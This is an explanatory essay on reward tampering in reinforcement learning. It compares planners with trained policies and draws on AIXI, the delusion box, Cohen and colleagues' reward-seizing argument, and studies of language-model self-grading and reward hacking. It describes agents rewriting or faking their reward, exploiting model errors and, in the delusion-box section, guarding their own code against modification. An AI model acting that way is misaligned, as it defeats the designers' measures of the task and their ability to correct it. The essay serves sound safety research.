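# Planners, trained policies and the risk that an agent interferes with its own reward

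## Rewards, world models and policies

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine acts, some process scores the result, and the learning method uses that score, called the reward, to improve what the machine does next. The scoring process is part of the world and can involve a sensor, a program, a location in computer memory, or a person. A machine with enough information about the world may therefore also have information about how its own reward is produced. Whether it uses that information depends on how it chooses its actions.

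Suppose two cleaning robots work in the same office and earn reward for the dirt they collect. A console in the corner runs the program that computes the reward, and anyone who reaches the console can change the program. Both robots have stored the fact that the console sets their reward and can state it when asked, but only one goes to the console while the other keeps vacuuming. Before acting, the first robot predicts how much reward each of several plans would bring, and it predicts more from going to the console than from any amount of cleaning. The second robot doesn't compare plans. It does what past rewards made it likely to do in similar situations, and because it never touched the console during training, no reward ever made it more likely to go there.

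### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary is standard and comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they call the learner and decision-maker the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. One step later the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. One of their examples, similar to the cleaning robots, is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. Each time the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

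In this framework the agent's goal is a large total, which may mean giving up some reward now. The total from step *t* onward is the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and *T* is the last step. Tasks without a natural end need a variant in which later rewards count for less. The can-collecting robot cannot predict exactly how long its battery will last, so it maximizes the return it can expect on average.

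A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions. The textbook's *Introduction* uses the word for anything from a lookup table to a lengthy search, so both cleaning robots have policies in this broad sense, but they compute them differently.

The *reward channel* is the physical and computational process that produces the reward number and delivers it to the agent or to the algorithm that trains it. For the cleaning robots, it might include a scale under the dustbin, the program on the console and the link that carries the result. The *observed reward* is the number that arrives, whatever its cause. A *reward intervention* is an action meant to raise the reward by acting on the channel itself instead of doing the task.

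The standard theory allows an agent to know how its rewards are produced. Sutton and Barto remark that an agent often knows a good deal about this, and that the line between agent and environment marks the limit of its control, "not of its knowledge". They do assume that the agent cannot change the reward computation at will, because that computation defines the task. The console breaks this assumption, but the mathematics still applies because the console is one more object in the environment and its reward is treated like any other. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude that a bare Markov decision process, the textbook's formal model of agent and environment, does not contain enough information to distinguish tampering from ordinary success. An analyst has to specify which part of the environment counts as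 the reward function, and under what conditions the designers meant it to work.

### Wireheading, reward tampering and badly written rewards

The older word for a reward intervention is *wireheading*, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an article on idealized agents, treats the two as the same thing. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats. The rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

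Writers on AI have since used "wireheading" in both broader and narrower senses. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) gives one of the broader definitions, in which an agent wireheads when it takes over a narrow channel meant to measure its goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who enter the scores, or pumps air into a small dome around every barometer. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be disastrous, but it would not be wireheading, because it really would raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere. Armstrong does not expect a sharp line between the two cases, because the small domes could grow until they merged, and one case would gradually become the other.

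Leo Gao, in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, keeps the word for something much smaller, direct tampering with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues prefer *reward tampering* as the general term and divide it in two. Reward function tampering changes the program that turns information into reward, or changes that program's output. Input tampering leaves the program alone and feeds it false information, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. For a robot whose reward depends on the weight of dirt it collects, the vocabularies sort out roughly like this:

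| What the robot does | Everitt and colleagues | Gao | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips out its dustbin and collects the same dirt again | gaming | specification gaming | probably not wireheading |
| Presses on the scale under the dustbin | input tampering | input tampering | wireheading |
| Rewrites the reward program at the console | reward function tampering | reward function tampering | wireheading |
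| Overwrites the number that the program puts out | reward function tampering | wireheading | wireheading |

The recycled dirt is the only entry that is not a reward intervention. The scale, the program and the link all work as designed, but the designers rewarded the weight of dirt collected when they wanted a clean floor. A well-known real case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of racing to the finish.

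Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, but they draw the boundaries of these terms differently. Africa and Ting count wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. So does the taxonomy in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which lists reward tampering alongside the rewriting of software tests. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has separate headings for exploiting misspecified objectives and for directly manipulating the channel. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, but acknowledge that input tampering is a special kind of gaming.

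The distinction is still worth keeping because, as Africa and Ting point out, the remedies differ. A better reward function, one that rewards clean floor instead of the weight of dirt collected, stops the robot from recycling dirt. It does not stop the robot from using the console to replace whatever function the designers wrote. That problem requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward channel or, as Everitt and colleagues propose, has nothing to gain by controlling it.

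### Two ways to choose an action

A *world model* is a learned predictor that takes a state and an action and returns a likely next state and, in some designs, the next reward. A *planner* uses such a model to test plans without carrying them out. For each candidate plan, it runs the model forward step by step and adds up the predicted rewards, then acts on the plan with the highest total. The planning robot needs no practice at the console. It will go there based on what its model predicts, provided that its search reaches that plan and that it scores plans by the reward it expects to observe.

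*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents such as the idealized planner AIXI, includes almost exactly this case. One tile in a grid lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number feasible in the program, about 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than it could earn by the ordinary rules of the grid. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), most research on such exploits also deals with cases where the exploit is the best thing to do under the reward in question, and the open question is whether the agent finds it.

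An agent can also learn how to act in advance, instead of planning each decision. In *model-free learning*, the agent tries actions, and the learning method either makes an action more likely when high reward followed it or stores an estimate of the return each action tends to bring. Neither approach requires a model that predicts consequences. The result is called an *amortized policy* because the computation used in training is spread over all later decisions. Training takes a lot of computation, but each decision then takes little, because the policy goes from situation to action without a search. A chess program that plans uses the rules and a great deal of computation to work out moves and replies afresh in every position, whereas an amortized chess policy chooses a move based on what it learned from very many earlier games. It may play badly in positions unlike any in those games.

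A planner can thus do something new as soon as its model contains the relevant fact. An amortized policy changes mainly through more training, but it can also respond to a fact in its input if training has taught it to use facts of that kind, which matters a good deal for language models.

### Reward as an input and reward as a training signal

Much of the dispute over reward interventions is about whether the agent receives the reward. Everitt and colleagues treat the observed reward as the output of the reward process and an input to the agent, which chooses its actions to make that input large. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer takes nearly the opposite view of neural network training. Ringer argues that the model never receives the reward, which is used only to select the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Ringer compares training to a breeder who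 asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do, rather than to the usual picture of a trainer who hands out biscuits. The breeder eventually gets a dog that sits on command without ever having given any dog a biscuit.

These accounts describe different objects. The textbook's agent includes the learning algorithm, which does receive reward. Sutton and Barto give reward two roles in a single paragraph, as what the agent tries to maximize and as the main basis for altering the policy. These roles can be separated by distinguishing the policy that acts from the algorithm that adjusts it. A planner's choice depends on predicted reward, so if the prediction for the console were lowered, the robot would go elsewhere. In a model-free policy, reward shaped the parameters during training, and when the trained robot rolls past the console, it need not contain any number representing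 what a visit would bring. Agents that store action values are an intermediate case, because they compare estimates of return, but those estimates come from rewards already experienced and not from a prediction of what the console would do.

The same scoring program can be used to choose an agent's outputs or to train the agent. Suppose a company has a program that rates a chatbot's answers. The company can have the chatbot write sixteen answers to each question and send out the one with the highest rating, or it can train the chatbot on the ratings and then switch the rating program off. The two methods may produce similar answers. But if the program has a flaw that no answer triggered during training, the flaw can do harm only in the first case, where the program still picks the answers.

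A fact about reward also differs from a reward. When a language model reads a description of its grader, the description is ordinary text input, which can affect the model's answer whatever part reward played in training. Training can also, in principle, produce a network that estimates which actions will earn reward and acts on the estimate. Ringer's argument is compatible with this possibility, but it removes the presumption that training on reward must produce such a network.

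### Representation, influence and pursuit

Watching a robot walk to the console or past it is not enough to tell what the robot is pursuing. There are three separate questions: whether the agent represents the fact about its reward, whether that fact influences its choice, and whether the agent pursues reward. For the planning robot, the answer to all three is yes. The trained robot represents the fact, but the fact does not influence its choice, and the robot does not pursue reward. Other combinations are possible. A planner that scores futures by how clean the floors will be might avoid the console because it predicts that a changed reward would lead to dirtier floors. In that case the fact influences the planner's choice even though the planner does not pursue reward.

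An agent can also intervene on its reward without any sign that it represents what it is doing. Africa and Ting had small language models answer a question and then grade their own answer, with the grade serving as the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the reward of Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. Under outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Part of the gap was overconfidence, since the model overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grades had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. The training method was model-free. The model could easily produce high grades by chance, and reward then reinforced them. This is enough to explain the result without assuming that the network represented where its reward came from.

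Asking a model what it believes is a poor way to settle the matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. After this training, the model expressed that view far more when questioned directly, in debate, under hostile prompts and when judging its own hacked answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems. Learning to cheat tends to make models misbehave more broadly. A prompt during training that called the cheating acceptable prevented this in the same set-up, but the implanted belief did not. Models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the belief nor the prompt. The belief was about whether hacking is acceptable,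 not how reward is produced, and the experiment tested its effect on later training rather than on a single decision. Still, a model can evidently state a view and defend it under pressure, then learn as though it did not hold that view.

A *reward-seeker* is a trained policy that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A policy can earn high reward without meeting either condition. They measure the influence of these beliefs by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and comparing how the copies behave. A difference is good evidence that the belief affects the model's choices, but it does not establish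 the model's ultimate goal, because a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification would both respond to the belief. The researchers' definition deliberately covers both.

Planners and trained policies differ in degree. Sutton and Barto describe a spectrum from trial-and-error learning to deliberate planning. In their example, a chess master chooses a move partly by anticipating replies and partly by an immediate sense of the position. A planner that looks two steps ahead will miss a console ten steps away, and a trained network may carry out something like a search internally. Many working systems combine the two by design. AlphaGo, for example, uses a trained policy to suggest moves and a search to choose between them.

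## How a planner turns a fact about its reward into a plan

The planner's rule fits in one formula. Write a plan as a sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_H$, where *H* is the *horizon*, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and let $\hat r_k$ stand for the reward that the model predicts at step *k*. The planner chooses

$$\arg\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_H} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_1 + \hat r_2 + \cdots + \hat r_H\right]$$

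which is the plan with the highest expected sum of predicted rewards. The expectation averages over the possible outcomes of a plan, weighted by the probability the model gives them.

The formula takes one number for each plan and picks the plan with the largest. It has no term for cleaning or interference, so it compares a plan to rewrite the reward program with a plan to vacuum by their numbers alone. A planner can therefore head for the console even if its designer never added a wish for control or a dislike of being supervised. Everitt and colleagues derive the incentive to tamper from the objective of maximizing observed reward, and deliberately assume little else about the agent.

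### The console in numbers

Suppose the planning robot has ten steps left in its shift. Cleaning gives a reward of 1 per step, so a plan to clean throughout scores 10. The console is three steps away, and the robot gets no reward on the way. Once there, it can change the program so that each of the remaining seven steps gives a reward of 5. That plan scores 3 × 0 + 7 × 5 = 35, so the robot chooses it.

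If we delete from the model the fact that the console sets the reward, and leave the search and the scoring rule unchanged, the model predicts a reward of 0 for a trip to the console and 10 for cleaning, so the robot vacuums. The two versions of the robot have the same objective and differ only in what their models predict.

The robot doesn't have to be sure that the console works. If its model assigns probability *p* to the console working, and the plan earns 0 otherwise, the trip has an expected reward of 35*p*. This is better than cleaning when *p* exceeds 10/35, or about 0.29. The threshold is lower if the robot can still earn some reward after a failed attempt. For example, if it could return to cleaning for the last seven steps and earn 7, the trip would be better whenever *p* exceeded 3/28, or about 0.11.

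The probability of success that makes tampering worthwhile is much lower if the robot can use what it learns. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard or the satisfaction of its operators, and that gains by taking over the keyboard once to find out. A robot that plans over a hundred ten-step shifts would gain from testing the console once even if the chance of success were 1 percent, because the test risks a reward of 10 and success adds 25 in every shift. As a remedy, the paper proposes an agent that values each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models. Such an agent leaves the console alone as long as one plausible model predicts that going to it earns nothing.

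### What the word "automatically" hides

A planner acts on a fact about its reward only if five conditions are met. The model has to represent the fact, the planner has to score plans by observed reward, the search has to generate the relevant plan, the horizon has to be long enough to include the resulting reward, and the prediction has to be accurate in states the robot has never visited. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others are met.

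If the robot's model covers only the floor plan and the dirt, it omits the console's effect, and the robot behaves as it did when we deleted that fact. The idealized planner AIXI avoids this omission by definition because its models include every computable environment, but a trained model contains only what it learned from its data and training objective.

The model can also contain a fact that doesn't affect the score. A planner that scores clean floors could predict the 35 points correctly, but they would not raise a plan's score. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a clear example in a navigation task with two rooms and a door. The planner looked for actions whose predicted result was close to a goal image, and it measured closeness by the squared distance between the model's internal codes for the two. A simple linear readout of those codes recovered 99 percent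 of the variation in the agent's position. But the squared distance stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so walking away from the goal could improve the score. When Singh kept the same model and replaced only the score with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two states, success on goals a hundred steps away rose from 26 to 98 percent. The result comes from one small environment and needs repeating elsewhere.

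Even with the right model and score, a search can miss the plan. Many planners use the *cross-entropy method*, which samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted scores, samples again around them, and repeats. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes its own planner as limited because longer plans enlarge the space this method must search and make good sequences hard to find. If reaching a console takes ten exact moves, with four possible moves at each step, there are 1,048,576 possible routes, and 9,000 random samples have less than a 1 percent chance of including the right one. Refining the samples doesn't help, because a plan that gets nine-tenths of the way to the console earns no reward and scores below a plan that cleans.

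A robot that looks four steps ahead compares a reward of 5 for the console with 4 for cleaning, so it goes to the console. A robot that looks only three steps ahead compares 0 with 3. It repeats this comparison after every step, so it never sets out for the console, however many steps remain in its shift. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how much a short horizon reduces success when prediction is perfect. They gave a planner the real simulator in place of a learned model, let it look five steps ahead, and scored plans by how near a robot arm and its objects came to a target. Over sixteen tasks, success fell from 92 percent when the target was five steps away to 41 percent when it was twenty steps away. A learned model did about as well as the simulator at twenty steps, which suggests that the horizon and the scoring caused the drop.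 The console would be harder to reach than these targets, because the robot earns nothing for getting closer to it. Some planners add an estimate of the reward beyond the horizon, which can make up for looking only a few steps ahead, but the estimate has to include the reward from the console.

Predictions about unvisited states can be too low or too high. If a robot has only ever received rewards of 0 and 1, its model may never predict more than 1, so it will undervalue a console that gives a reward of 5. Or the model may predict 5 at a console that now requires a password. The robot then makes the trip, so the outdated information has changed its behaviour without raising its reward.

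### Models that predict only what matters for choice

A planner can use a world model that doesn't describe the world. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a DeepMind system that matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. MuZero first turns its recent observations into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers inside the network. A second component takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third component predicts a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (how much reward should follow) from each hidden state. A tree search combines these predictions to compare courses of action.

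Training at time *t* unrolls the model for *K* hypothetical steps (five in the published experiments) and minimizes the sum of three errors, along with a term that keeps the parameters small:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right]$$

The symbols $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and policy. Their targets are the observed reward $u$, an estimate $z$ of the return computed from later rewards, and the action probabilities $\pi$ that the search produced. No term in the sum compares the hidden state with the true state of the world or trains the network to reconstruct what it observed.

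*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a model *value-equivalent* if it produces the same *Bellman updates* as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A Bellman update revises the value of a state by adding the next reward to the value of what follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that MuZero's transitions have no explicit target, so such a model can predict value correctly but observations incorrectly.

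What the model learns about the reward channel depends on the robot's history. If nobody touched the console while the robot gathered its data, no observed reward depended on it, so the model's hidden state could leave out the console without increasing the training errors. If the robot once bumped into the console and its reward jumped from 1 to 5, training pushes the model to predict that jump, because the reward target is the observed reward. The model can do this without representing the program, by learning that certain actions in that corner precede a reward of 5. A value-equivalent model therefore tends to omit the reward channel until an intervention succeeds, and offers little protection afterwards.

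The theory has a similar limit. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, for a variant of MuZero's loss and under a smoothness assumption, that minimizing the loss for the policy that gathered the data also minimizes a value-equivalence error for that policy. The result does not cover a different policy, such as one that visits the console. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's predictions in practice. They trained 20 or more agents on each of three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout) and compared the predicted and true total reward for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

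He and colleagues then replaced MuZero's learned action probabilities with equal ones, so that the search no longer favoured particular actions. This search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks, and on the pole it did much worse than the same search with the true model. With the learned probabilities, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, for which the model's predictions were better. So a robot built like MuZero that has never been at the console would be hindered from going there both because its model probably lacks the reward for doing so and because its search favours what it has done before.

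### When the high score is a mistake

A model can also wrongly predict a high reward. Suppose the robot predicts reward from camera images, and an accident of training makes it predict 5 per step for standing in front of a striped curtain three steps away. The planner's rule cannot distinguish going to the curtain from going to the real console.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Observed reward | Dirt collected |
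|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for ten steps | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Go to the working console | 35 | 35 | no |
| Stand at the curtain | 35 | 0 | no |

At the console, the robot uses a true fact about its reward channel and receives the reward. No reward arrives at the curtain, where the search has found an input that the reward predictor scores wrongly. An observer who looked only at predicted reward, or only at the neglected floor, would treat the two as the same failure. Comparing predicted with observed reward distinguishes them, unless a company installs the learned predictor as the actual reward program. In that case the robot would receive a reward of 5 per step at the curtain. It would be exploiting a badly specified reward, and would still not need to know how the reward reaches it.

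Search makes such mistakes more likely because it selects for them. If each plan's score is its true value plus random error, the top-scoring plan tends to have a large positive error. With normally distributed errors, the top score among ten equally good plans is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and among a thousand by about 3.2. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this effect in language models that solve mathematics problems step by step, while a learned scorer determines which partial solutions to extend. They show that dead ends become more likely to get falsely high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. Their alternative search keeps a varied set of well-scored partial solutions instead of only the highest, and it improved on ordinary guided search by 17 to 35 percent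 on average. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beats repeated sampling when there are few samples but falls behind as the number grows.

Errors in predicting what an action leads to can mislead a planner just as errors in predicting reward can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as *exploitable* if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the real environment. With $J$ for the expected return of a policy, $T$ for the real dynamics and $T'$ for the learned ones, this means

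$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that, in finite environments and over any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or predicts that they are all equally good. A model counts as exploitable even if it only reverses the order of two nearly equal policies, and the theorem doesn't show that a search would find a harmful reversal. The paper also bounds the size of the reversals. For rewards between 0 and 1, if the effective horizon is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, then no policy can be better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. With an effective horizon of 10 and an error of 0.001, this rules out reversals larger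 than about 0.1, on a scale where the return can reach 10. Increasing the horizon to 100 multiplies this bound by 100.

### Experiments on planners and model errors

The most direct measurements come from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran the cross-entropy method on world models that other groups had released, using the method's released settings of 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds. They executed the current plan after every round, rather than only the final plan, which shows whether more search helps. On Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal, success rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and to 28 percent when they extended the search to 60. Over the same rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting steadily closer to the goal.

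Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. They looked for a warning sign in the model's own predictions but found no reliable one. On the Wall task, the predicted score hardly distinguished good plans from bad ones, as one would expect after a search that optimized that score.

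On Wall they traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model learned to underestimate how far an action would carry the agent, so the search favoured actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 percent and raised final success to 82 percent. An easier repair left the world model unchanged and added a small network that estimated the total action needed to move between each pair of predicted states. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match the estimates, which raised success to 76 percent.

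These planners scored closeness to a goal image, whereas *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests a reward predictor. Its planner uses the true simulator, so any failure must come from the reward predictor. The search method, *model predictive path integral control*, samples action sequences around a policy that imitates the recorded data, then averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. With the true reward, this search raised the return from 412 to 980 on a simulated running robot and from 898 to 1,090 on a drawer task. The reward predictor was learned from human preferences between pairs of behaviours. Its high agreement with people on the comparisons they had decided was not enough to make planning with it safe. Within each task, the true return lay close to a single curve when plotted against how far the planner's weighting had moved from its starting proposals. A reward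 predictor's accuracy on ordinary behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a search selects for high scores.

The type of search may also matter, but the results conflict. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the cross-entropy method with gradient descent, which adjusts the actions in whatever direction improves the predicted result. On 50 maze problems, gradient descent produced plans that looked good in the model but failed in the simulator, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method lost no problems on the same maze task but lost 64 of the 122 it had solved on Wall, so its apparent robustness seems to be due to the maze rather than the method. In a navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned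 World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners overestimated their returns by about 2. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based optimization with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

Retraining a model on data from the places a planner visits does not reliably improve planning. Agrawal and colleagues ran the gradient planner, used the simulator to record where its actions actually led, and retrained the model on the results. The success rate stayed at 76 percent on a block-pushing task and 80 percent on Wall. Training on small perturbations chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible raised these rates to 92 and 96 percent. The researchers attribute this to the perturbations smoothing the predicted scores, which leaves fewer false peaks for gradient descent to climb.

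Some planners show little exploitation of errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step. Replanning corrects errors about where an action leads, since the next observation shows where the agent really is. But replanning alone won't make a robot leave the curtain, because its model still predicts a reward of 5 for the next step there. The robot will leave only if it retrains its reward predictor on the zeros it receives. At the console, the same retraining would confirm the prediction, because the robot really does receive 5 there.

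## AIXI and the argument that an advanced planner would seize its reward

A real planner may fail to act on a fact about its reward because its model omits the fact or because its search never reaches a plan that uses it. AIXI, the idealized planner defined by Marcus Hutter, has neither limitation, because it models every computable environment and searches every course of action up to its horizon. Nobody can build AIXI, but it shows what a planner would do with a perfect model and a perfect search. The best-known argument that an advanced agent would seize its reward channel grew out of work on AIXI.

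### AIXI's equation

At step *k*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step that counts. The equation is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about how the world works, which takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight. Simpler hypotheses therefore start with more weight.

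The last sum includes only programs whose output matches both everything that has happened so far and the future under consideration. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that don't match, so a single wrong past reward rules a program out for good.

The bracket holds the total reward from now to step *m*. Each maximum to its left is a choice by the agent, and each sum covers everything the world might send back. Because the maxima and sums alternate, a later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The cleaning robot could plan to visit the console, look at the screen, and change the program only if nobody has locked it.

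Suppose AIXI controls the robot, and a person inspects the floor and types in the reward. Some programs in the mixture compute the reward from the state of the floor, and others from the keys pressed. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI has a model for every computable hypothesis, including "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Since this hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually.

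Counting bits shows how this could happen. Suppose the shortest keyboard program is 20 bits longer than the shortest floor program, because it also has to describe a keyboard. It then starts with about a millionth of the floor program's weight. While the person types correctly, the two programs predict the same rewards, so their relative weights don't change. Then the person's finger slips in view of the robot's camera, and a clean floor earns 1 instead of 5. Every surviving program has to reproduce the sight of the slip. In a keyboard program the odd reward follows from the slip, but a floor program needs extra bits to list it as an exception. If each exception takes 5 bits, the two programs have equal weight after four slips. AIXI could also find out which program is right by pressing a key itself.

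Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI would then find and carry out any policy that would let it take control and give itself the maximum reward. The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument for the same conclusion.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would cheat if given a simple way to do it. Their *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can rewrite the agent's observations before they arrive. The box runs whatever program the agent sends it, but at first it passes everything through unchanged. At every step, the agent sends one instruction to the box and one ordinary action to the world.

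Ring and Orseau compared four agents patterned on AIXI, which differ only in what they maximize and how they weight the future. An agent that maximizes reward uses the box to set its reward to 1, the highest possible value. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

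$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is a probability of two-thirds. The real threshold is probably lower, because the calculation assumes the agent earns nothing by trying a box that turns out not to exist.

Their goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations first pass a fixed test, and every step of delay halves the score. If it can fake the required observations in three steps but needs ten to reach the goal honestly, it uses the box once *P* exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it looks for observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and a sequence it wrote itself rules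 out very few. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

In the second case, the agent's goal is tested only against its observations, so this doesn't show that every planner with a goal would deceive itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a utility function that scores the agent's model of the world instead.

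When they use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-maximizing agent can fake its reward by changing only one number, so it can still watch what people are doing.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. The best reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only by losing its code.

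### A reward that is right by definition

The arguments about AIXI and the delusion box don't settle what an agent with limited powers would do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne's 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* applies the argument to advanced agents in general, provided that they learn about their goal from what they observe. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains it with a thought experiment about a magic box.

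The magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so rewarding the agent with it cannot encourage the wrong thing. But the designers still have to get the number to the agent, so they point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits in the picture, and use the result as the agent's reward. The agent has no ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

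At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, reward equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's computation.) An agent that acted on the distal model would try to improve the world. It might still seek power, but only to the extent that this made the world better, since the box measures how good the world is.

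The agent can test the two models by putting a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model. No test can refute the proximal model and support the distal one, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The 2022 paper concludes that an agent can never establish from its rewards that the designers cared about something in the world rather than the sending of the reward itself.

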